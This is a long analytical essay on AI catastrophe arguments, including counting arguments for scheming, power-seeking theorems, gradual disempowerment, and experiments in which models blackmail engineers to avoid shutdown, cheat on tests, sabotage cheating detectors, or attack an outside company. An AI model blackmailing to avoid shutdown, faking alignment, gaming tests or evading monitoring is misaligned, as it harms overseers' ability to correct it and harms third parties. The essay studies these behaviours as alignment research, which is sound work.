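Even if most possible aims are bad, a model won't necessarily be likely to end up with a bad one, because developers don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds, just as living things didn't get their proteins by shuffling amino acids. Gyges thinks the pessimistic case as a whole is based on inferring a model's likely aims from the range of possible ones, and quotes Yudkowsky on the number of possible minds. A description a million bits long can pick out any of 2^1,000,000 minds, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. This is a fair point about which minds could exist, but it doesn't show which ones developers are likely to build.

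The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed a more careful version of this argument in a report on scheming. He defines a schemer as a model that behaves well in training as a way of getting power later. A model needs fairly specific aims to score well without scheming, but a schemer can score well with almost any long-term aim, because nearly all such aims give it a reason to behave while people are checking. So there are more kinds of schemer than of non-schemer, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser argument that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

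Belrose and Pope (2024) parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, using a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. If the network trains on 992 examples, 19,999^99,999,008 assignments, or roughly 1 followed by 430 million zeros, still get all 992 right. Almost all of them give nonsense on the remaining pairs. By the logic of counting, a network that masters its training examples should therefore fail on new sums, but the networks in the experiment that Belrose and Pope describe learned to add.

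Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent solutions that don't generalize. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for failing on fresh examples and produced ones that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training reliably misses these bad solutions, even though they are often very close to the good ones it finds.

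*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle, to show why it is a mistake to treat every possibility as equally likely. In the puzzle, you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle. How likely is the part of the line inside the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle? If you join two random points on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. If you choose the line's distance from the centre at random, it is 1/2, and if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line. Likewise, "a random aim" is undefined until someone specifies how the aim is chosen.

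Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting arguments doesn't support a figure that low. Refuting an argument for scheming removes one reason to expect it, but being nearly certain that it won't happen requires separate reasons. They offer a few, including that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. That's plausible, but it isn't close to a measurement of the probability.

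### Restating the argument in terms of what training favours

Defenders of the argument answered that they had never meant a bare count. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, several proposed weighting each aim by how strongly training favours it. Let *w(a)* be the weight of an aim *a*, and consider only the aims that would earn a high score in training. The probability that the model ends up with the intended aim is then

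*w*(intended) ÷ the sum of *w(a)* over all the high-scoring aims.

Suppose the intended aim has a weight of 1,000 and 500 unwanted aims have a weight of 1 each. A simple count gives the intended aim 1 chance in 501, but weighting gives it 1,000 in 1,500, or two in three. With 5,000 unwanted aims, it would be one in six. The result depends on the weights, and the leading proposal is that training favours whatever is simple. This answers the parody, because the rule for addition is far simpler than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers. It is less reassuring about aims, since a simple aim need not be a good one.

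The parody also misses that scheming is harder to detect than bad arithmetic. A network that hasn't learned to add will get new sums wrong, but a competent schemer would keep getting them right, so success on new examples is strong evidence against bad arithmetic and hardly any evidence against scheming. This only applies to models that understand their situation and can plan around it. One of the argument's defenders agreed that counting provides "negligible evidence" for doom if scheming of that kind isn't a realistic possibility. He also noted that deceit takes extra computation, because the model has to track both the truth and its story, though he thought this might matter very little.

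A small experiment raised in the same discussion partly supports both sides. In 2023 Langosco and colleagues described a program that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It had learned to go right, which worked perfectly in training, and it still went right when they moved the coin. Putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to teach it to go for the coin. But the researchers knew what to vary, and developers can't do the same for a real opportunity to seize power because they can't safely create one.

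In the 2026 discussion of Bertrand's paradox, a commenter who defended counting arguments also let the details of training override the count. Using numbers he stressed were made up for illustration, he put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at about 1 in 10^9,999. He then guessed that pretraining on human text would raise it to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%.

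The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, yet clever animals very often have legs. Selection can make a property common even when few of the possible designs have it. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a training process that makes not killing us a common property of AI systems.

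### The case that alignment comes largely by default

Optimists argue that training on human text already gives AI systems most of what they need to behave well. As recently as 2019, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, prominent researchers including Russell were debating whether anyone could ever get an AI to understand human values. The famous systems of the time learned by playing games such as Go against themselves, which could not teach them what a promise is. Language models learn from what people write, and predicting it well requires some grasp of promises, cruelty and embarrassment. By the end of pretraining, a model can continue a text in the voice of a conscientious nurse or a swindler. Fine-tuning then only has to make the nurse's voice the usual one, which may take only a fairly modest amount of training.

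Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, states the view most directly. He argues that models learn during pretraining what is good and bad, and that further training quickly pushes them towards the good. He had expected reinforcement learning to cause much more reward hacking than it has. He also thinks developers can use each well-behaved model to help supervise the next. If he is right, Cotra's judges matter less than they seem to, because the model already leans strongly towards honesty before they score any answers.

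Others have also become less worried, though not to the same extent. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he was nervous in early 2025 that more reinforcement learning would make models deceptive, but then found that quite simple measures dealt with the problems he was seeing.

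These writers include a lot of safety work in the default. Garriga-Alonso wants developers to keep doing "all the obvious things for alignment". Leike's simple measures were training examples and scoring rules that his colleagues designed to stop particular kinds of misbehaviour. He says in a footnote that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that was just as capable. If simple measures can determine a model's character, developers still have to choose the right ones. So "alignment by default" is the claim that today's methods will probably be enough if developers keep using them. It doesn't support dropping those methods, though it might justify spending the next million dollars on something else.

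### Why some of the people who align models are still worried

An AI system can understand human values without acting on them, just as a swindler can understand honesty without being honest. The optimists' case depends on fine-tuning selecting a character that acts on good values, and on that character persisting through any later training.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who runs a team at Anthropic that tries to find weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, calls the models of the time "pretty well aligned". But he worries that developers had so far faced only the easy version of the problem, in which a person can read what a model did and see whether it was wrong. In early 2024 he had described three ways a model might acquire bad aims, and he later reassessed each one.

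Pretraining alone might create a model with bad aims. Hubinger used to put the chance of this being a catastrophic problem at 5–10% and now puts it at 1–5%, because networks trained only to predict text still behave like predictors, without aims of their own, even as they have grown larger.

Reinforcement learning might also select a bad character from those the model can play. He had put the chance of this at 10–15%. It has happened, but the bad characters have been easy to catch, partly because they write out their intentions in plain language. He expects catching them to get harder as models get stronger. A weak model can't convincingly play a superintelligent AI, so training favours characters closer to fictional robots. A stronger model can base its performance on its best guess about how a real superintelligence would behave, and a bad character of that kind might hide much better.

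The possibility that worries Hubinger most, which he puts at 20–25%, involves training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so training would strengthen the habit of acquiring them. With enough of this training, a model might stop resembling any character from human writing and become a consistent planner with its own aims. It would then have a reason to fake good behaviour so that developers didn't change those aims, and if it did, its training scores would no longer correct it. In November 2025 he thought developers had done too little such training for anyone to know whether this would happen.

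This is the most serious challenge to alignment by default, because even if the optimists' evidence is right, it may not continue to hold. The character that a model gets from human text might be deeply rooted, or enough reinforcement learning might wear it away. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks the worry about alien aims is real but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Such aims are most dangerous in a system that pursues long-term results as hard as it can, and he points out that developers don't have to build systems like that. That is true, but a model that can run a company is worth a lot of money, and Hubinger thinks the industry is clearly heading in that direction.

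### Is the pessimistic case testable?

Barnett and colleagues' more basic objection is that no observation seems to count against the pessimists' view. Millions of people use AI models every day in situations that training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. The biscuits are consistent with that suspicion, but in their view it would be silly to believe it without specific evidence.

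The comparison with a colleague is a little unfair, since we know a great deal about colleagues in general and nobody has repeatedly adjusted this one's brain until his behaviour was rated well. Garriga-Alonso's post contains a better form of the objection. Perfect concealment would make good behaviour uninformative, but early models were bad at concealment. They wrote out their reasoning where people could read it and weren't clever enough to keep a plot out of it. If training commonly produced hidden hostile aims, some of those plots should have shown up, but he says that nobody has seen a model scheming to take over the world.

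The two sides also disagree about what other alarming behavior by models means. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks, chatbots that fed users' delusions, and the model Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are familiar human vices. They seem to be right, though a powerful system with ordinary human vices would also be worrying.

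Cotra foresaw this deadlock in 2022. She wrote that researchers would find less and less misbehaviour whether safety training was really working or models were learning to anticipate the tests. That may well be true, but anyone who says good behaviour proves nothing, because a schemer would behave well too, can't then treat every piece of bad behaviour as strong confirmation. The criticism that the case is untestable applies more to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Hubinger, who said in advance which kinds of training worried him and lowered one of his estimates when the evidence went against it.

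### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect visible misbehaviour to keep falling, so that trend won't settle the question. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. More informative evidence would come from cases where a model with good aims would behave differently from one that seeks high scores.

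Developers could train a model with judges who are wrong about certain facts the developers know. If Cotra is right, a capable model should learn to repeat the judges' errors, and more skilfully as it becomes more capable. If Garriga-Alonso is right, it should mostly keep telling the truth, at least when its instructions make clear that people want the truth.

Score-seeking should also make a model behave worse when it believes nobody is checking. Leike's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 is mild evidence against this. His team removed some training data that had made the model too good at noticing tests, and the finished model was both less aware of tests and better behaved. He thinks this awareness had a fairly small effect on the results. The pessimists' case would be stronger if the difference between how models behave when they think they are being checked and when they don't grew with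 each new model.

Long tasks provide the clearest test of Hubinger's view. If he is right, models with a lot of practice running businesses should start to gather resources and influence that their instructions don't call for, and should hide it increasingly well. If the character learned from human text is robust, the same practice should make models better at managing while they still do what the owners ask. Researchers can already run this test on small models they have deliberately trained to misbehave.

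Interpretability tools might reveal aims that a model's behaviour conceals. Hubinger argues that a more capable model will be better at acting well when observed, but not obviously better at doing so without thinking about the observer. Cotra's account would gain support if researchers kept finding computations about how to satisfy the judges behind answers that looked perfectly honest. If good tools kept finding no such computations in very capable models, that would count heavily against her account, provided the same tools could detect hidden aims that researchers had deliberately planted in models.

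## Would uncorrected faults in AI lead to catastrophe?

Most faults in machines do limited damage. Russell's imaginary robot that cooks the family cat has an aim its makers didn't intend, but the damage goes no further. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that even the contamination from a wrecked nuclear plant, though hard to clean up, doesn't try to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up. A capable AI with the wrong aim might try to do both, and the argument for catastrophe depends on whether it would have a reason to.

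### Why almost any aim might call for power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI would usually try to stay switched on and gain resources, whatever its aim. A machine that someone has switched off can't achieve its aim, and money, energy and computing power help with most aims. Bostrom developed this idea, now called instrumental convergence. In an older illustration by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the whole planet and everyone on it into computers. Mathematicians used AI to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without such a disaster, but that tells us little about the risk, because nobody thinks today's systems could convert a planet if they tried.

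Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe a world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward function that gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

Suppose an agent must end up in one of four states and stay there, and one of the four is being switched off. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the agent does better by avoiding it. With 999 alternatives instead of three, being switched off is best in only one of every 1,000 assignments. The proof uses the fact that whenever the off state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with another state's produces a reward function that favours the other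 state.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V\**(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2, while one that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3. In Pac-Man, avoiding immediate death is best in the long run under most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's real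 score.

A lot of this "power-seeking" is harmless. The same results suggest that a robot will avoid smashing a vase, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would gather resources at other people's expense. Their results cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can see completely. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later extended them to many kinds of imperfect decision-maker.

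A more serious limit is that the theorems count reward functions, so they share the weakness of other counting arguments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep, replaces the off state. The agent can enter Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, and so developers could make a dangerous AI safe by telling it that Dreamland exists. A clever agent would presumably notice that these states are all much the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent will do.

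Thorstad also separates the claim that power would be useful to an AI from the claim that the AI would pursue it no matter what. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a real gap in the argument, but the example works because Thorstad has scruples, and a badly misaligned AI might not. He replies that language models understand morality well. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. That is only mild evidence of scruples, because a swindler could give the same answer. Instrumental convergence is best read as an account of what bad aims would lead to, not as a reason to expect them.

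Even an AI without scruples would have to weigh the effort and risk of seizing power. Katja Grace, in her list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, grants that ruling the universe would help her find romance, but says that achieving it would take so much that the idea is laughable. Suppose an AI gets 60% of what it wants by cooperating, all of it after a successful takeover and nothing after a failed one. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If cooperation already gets it 95%, it needs a chance above 95%. This fits *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a formal analysis which concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. The tendency to seek power predicts behaviour better when absolute or nearly absolute power is within reach, but nobody can safely run an experiment in that situation.

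### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last premise concerns existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
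| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

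Carlsmith hesitated most over the third premise, because he thought testing would expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them, and the fifth, because a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) is far short of the end of human control. His low and high guesses for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and he asked readers not to rely heavily on any of the numbers. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

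AI has advanced so far since then that the first two premises now look much more likely to be true. If both were certain, the product would rise only to 9.9%. An estimate above 10% must therefore rely partly on greater pessimism about the later premises or on routes to disaster that the list omits.

*The Basic Case For Doom*, a forum post, makes a shorter argument that is similarly sensitive to the probabilities chosen. It has four premises: people will build superintelligent AI, it will pursue long-term goals, nobody will manage to align it, and an unaligned one will kill everyone or do something about as bad. The chance that all four are true is about 6% if each is 50% likely, 24% at 70% each, and 66% at 90% each, so two people can find every premise plausible and still reach estimates that differ tenfold. The post puts the premises at 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which also gives about 6%.

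These products are also unreliable because the premises are not independent. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard to control, in which case each of the four premises is 90% likely, or easy to control, in which case each is 10% likely. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four are true is about 33%, not the 6% that multiplying the four chances gives. One premise can also make another less likely. If power-seeking AI is easy to build by accident and misbehaves early and openly, companies will build dangerous prototypes more often but release fewer of them. Carlsmith tried to deal with this by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, but he admitted that it is hard to imagine properly what the world would look like in that case.

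The number of steps in an argument also affects the estimate. People are reluctant to assign 99% to any step, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total probability. For example, ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. Merging steps, however, can hide places where something might go right. Carlsmith still got about 5% when he reduced his six premises to three, which is mildly reassuring, though he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

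Finally, multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions gives the chance of only one route to catastrophe. Power-seeking AI might cause a catastrophe without meeting all six, for example if someone builds it out of curiosity when there is no strong incentive to. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a combined chance of about 14%. Carlsmith's list also leaves out disasters in which no AI seeks power.

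### Losing influence without a takeover

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a slower catastrophe than the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers, which he thinks is probably wrong. In his scenario, machine learning makes people better and better at getting what they can measure. A police force, for instance, can measure reported crime more easily than safety, and a powerful system told to reduce reported crime might find it easiest to discourage people from reporting it. If AI ran most institutions this way, the figures would keep improving while the things they were supposed to track got worse. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He thinks there could also be a "bang", because training might favour patterns of behaviour that extend their own influence, and these could eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

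People might see the trouble coming and still be unable to reverse it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the situation to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. By then, almost everyone working would be one of these employees, and they wouldn't want the change reversed.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI ever plotted for power. Institutions serve people now partly because people can vote and boycott, but also because institutions need people to do the work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending is around 70%. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their labour. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, employers no longer need that labour and people lose the income. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business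 to one that doesn't, and young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people control all of an economy worth 100 and later control 5% of one worth 10,000. They are five times richer, but they decide almost nothing. This relative disempowerment could look like a golden age for quite a while. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

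Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios put up remarkably little resistance. In them, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and no feedback works in the opposite direction. In real societies, people react to what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

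He is surely right that people would notice and fight back. But Kulveit and colleagues considered this, and they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so people would become less able to resist as the need to do so grew. Oil states offer a partial test. Many governments that live on oil money are autocratic, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. So a country that protected its citizens' influence while they still had bargaining power might preserve it. Resistance also makes "gradual" a doubtful description, since a fight over AI could end in either firm controls or a violent crisis.

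### What might keep faults small

AI Impacts published Grace's list in August 2022, and most of it is about quantities that the argument for catastrophe leaves out. She accepts that companies want AI that pursues goals but asks how single-mindedly it would do so. An AI that runs Walmart's business might plan and negotiate well without looking for strange new ways to make Walmart profitable. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who will do anything for the firm. In one of Grace's hopeful scenarios, most demand is for systems that turn an input into an output. That scenario now looks less likely, because AI companies sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Her broader point has held up better, because commercial agents still behave much more like employees than like single-minded maximisers.

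She also doubts that a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. An image generator trained on photographs makes convincing faces, without leaving out features such as the nose. If AI learned values as well as it learns faces, its mistakes might be no bigger than the differences between one decent person and another. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI's values must be perfect. But searching for the image that a network rates as most face-like is much riskier than generating a typical face, because the search can produce something nobody would recognise. Whether small errors in values stay small probably depends on whether the AI acts in typical ways or searches hard for whatever it rates highest.

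Intelligence may also bring less power than people assume. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an ordinary modern American who can order drinks from across the world. The American's power comes from other people's accumulated knowledge and from a place in society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a legendary mathematician, joined it. An AI that couldn't own property or hold office would be at a disadvantage however clever it was. These points make a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system much less likely. They are less reassuring about millions of copies that share what they learn, and Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating.

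Grace's parallel with corporations is probably the best test of the argument for AI catastrophe. Corporations pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, seek power and can do things no individual can, yet they haven't destroyed the world. The argument therefore depends on a relevant difference between AI and corporations. One candidate is that a corporation consists of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Replacing the staff with AI would remove that check, so the parallel is reassuring only while companies still need human workers. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

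Defences improve too. A rogue AI would face people with AI tools of their own, and perhaps many other AI systems as capable as itself. A failed early attempt would also alert people to the danger. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which one system far outstrips the rest of the world.

Using AI systems to defend against faulty ones works less well if the defending systems share the fault, which is likely if developers trained them in the same way. Carlsmith adds that safe AI may cost more or do less than risky AI, which would handicap people who rely on safe AI for defence. Some attacks are also faster than the response to them. AI might help to design a vaccine in days, but health workers would still have to test it and give it to billions of people.

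### Will slow adoption leave time to correct mistakes?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue, by contrast, that AI is a tool whose effects arrive through ordinary economic and social processes, and that people should stop treating it as something like a separate species. "Normal" here doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

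A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, explains the stages these two computer scientists describe. Building a better language model is invention, using it in a new legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is usually slow, because firms have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy regulators. That gives people time to find faults before much depends on the system. If this is right, a fault in an AI becomes a catastrophe only after many people have ignored it for years.

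*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be right, but it isn't evidence against the essay. The pace of AI in 2026 is a better test. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that these are inventions and their claim was about diffusion. Evidence from the wider economy partly supports them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

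Adoption has been much faster in some places than in others, though. More than a billion people use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. These companies need no persuading to use it, their work is digital, and few outside rules slow them down. So the claim that adoption is slow seems right for hospitals and law firms but wrong for AI development. This exception matters because a system that acted to avoid correction could do a great deal from inside the company that built it.

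Slow adoption can also be a hazard. A hospital that takes five years to adopt AI is safe from a faulty AI doctor during that time, but it may have no AI defences against attackers who adopted the technology immediately.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the essay, warns readers not to change their view of the essay because of one product. The warning was fair-minded, because disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was winning the essay new readers at the time. By the same reasoning, one mathematical success shouldn't discredit it. But a whole year of rapid progress makes it harder to count on a long delay between a new ability and its widespread use.

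### Which side has to prove its case?

These arguments leave a great deal of uncertainty, and people disagree about what it implies. Optimists say that predictions about new technology are usually wrong, so a high estimate of doom must be overconfident. Pessimists answer that uncertainty is not reassuring when someone attempts something difficult for the first time, and that an engineer who doesn't know whether a new rocket will work should expect it to fail.

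Suppose an analyst's model of AI implies a 90% chance of disaster, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is sound. Her overall estimate also depends on her fallback, the chance of disaster she would assume if the model were unsound. If her fallback is 2%, because new technologies hardly ever end civilisations, the total is about 64%. If it is 50%, the total is 78%, and if it is 95%, because first attempts at very hard engineering usually fail, the total is about 92%. Doubt about a model therefore moves the estimate towards the fallback, which can be lower or higher than the model's answer. The main disagreement is about whether advanced AI is more like earlier inventions or more like a first rocket launch with a saboteur on board, and pointing out how little anyone knows doesn't settle it.

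Thorstad argues that nobody can show that AI will seek dangerous amounts of power without making substantial assumptions about what it wants and how it learns. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own scenario, which feels to him like one very specific way that things could go, and he thinks such visions are generally wrong. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI mostly worry about it already. These are good reasons not to start from a high probability of catastrophe. They don't justify starting from almost zero either, because that would require being nearly certain that at least one step in the argument fails.

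When we make a decision, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. American law required the company that wanted to sell thalidomide to show that the drug was safe, so Frances Kelsey never had to show that it was dangerous. A 5% chance of catastrophe can justify precautions even though catastrophe is unlikely, just as a 5% chance of crashing would keep most people off an aircraft.

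## How do today's models behave with and without safety measures?

Researchers can replace some of this guesswork with experiments that apply a safety measure to one of two copies of a model and compare how the copies behave. Each experiment tests a default in which that measure is missing but the rest of the safety work continues. No frontier lab has released an assistant with no safety training, so researchers have to infer how one would behave from experiments that leave out only part of the safety work.

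### Training a model to resist temptation

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional scenarios, including one in which the model could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4, one of the company's most capable models at the time, did so in up to 96% of runs. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which it had no tools to use. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the tendency to blackmail came mainly from pretraining, and the safety training did not remove it. When researchers put a smaller model through a reduced version of the same training, its misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off.

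This is some evidence against the view that models pick up good conduct from human text and need only a little training to show it. But the fault was fairly easy to fix. Anthropic tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The rate started at 22%. Training on examples of a model resisting very similar temptations cut it only to 15%, but it fell to 3% when the researchers rewrote the same examples to include reasoning about values. A different set of examples, in which a user describes a dilemma of their own and the model gives careful advice, worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about admirable AIs, reduced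 blackmail from 65% to 19%.

These results suggest that the benefit of more safety effort depends on the kind of training. For this fault, a modest amount of the right training removed most of the problem, much more than a larger amount of the obvious training did. Test scores can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in unfamiliar situations.

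The nearest thing to a controlled comparison on a commercial model came from a product decision at Anthropic, which trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. The first version's reinforcement learning included some "alignment environments", such as deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second version's training left these out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

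In September 2026, after Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems, Anthropic went back to a copy saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a broader set of alignment environments. The researchers then measured biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model carry on. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the copy with the extra environments 2.8. The extra environments roughly doubled the improvement over the midway copy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

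The scores are another model's judgments of twelve simulated scenarios. The retrained copy also had more alignment environments than the rejected first version, so we can't infer from its score how that version would have behaved. I find the original decision more worrying than the scores, because Anthropic tested both versions and saw hardly any difference between them. A company can drop a useful safety measure in good faith if its tests are too coarse to detect the measure's effect.

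### How a narrow fault spreads

Besides giving a model safety training, developers try to avoid teaching it bad habits by accident. Several experiments show what can happen when they fail.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the answer contained an undisclosed security hole. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of the harmful answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The effect almost disappeared when the user in each training example had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write insecure code without telling the user.

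In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied from question to question, so a figure like 20% depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask. The experiment shows that a narrow fault can spread, but not that it will in ordinary training, because developers have no reason to train a model on thousands of deliberately treacherous answers.

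In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment that was closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the company's real programming tasks, choosing ones they knew could be cheated in these ways. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and, in about 12% of attempts at one task, sabotaged code meant to detect cheating.

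Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating itself, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which was the most reliable. In inoculation prompting, the instructions during training tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer spreads to other behaviour.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. It used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the way to pass was to cheat, and a version of the same problems with the loopholes closed. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more willing to do things like blackmail someone to block a monitoring system. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

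Another replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found the wider misalignment only some of the time. Golechha, Black and Bloom ran it on open models at Britain's AI Security Institute. Jose and Stastny add that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in that study. The effect is real, but nobody yet knows how often it occurs or which remedy will work on a given model.

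Anthropic has since run a much larger version. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were exploitable, to approximate what might happen if a company made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. In one simulation, the only way to finish a task was to attack an outside company. The variant did so in 38% of runs, while Anthropic found that none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. The variant had also never attacked the company before the extra training.

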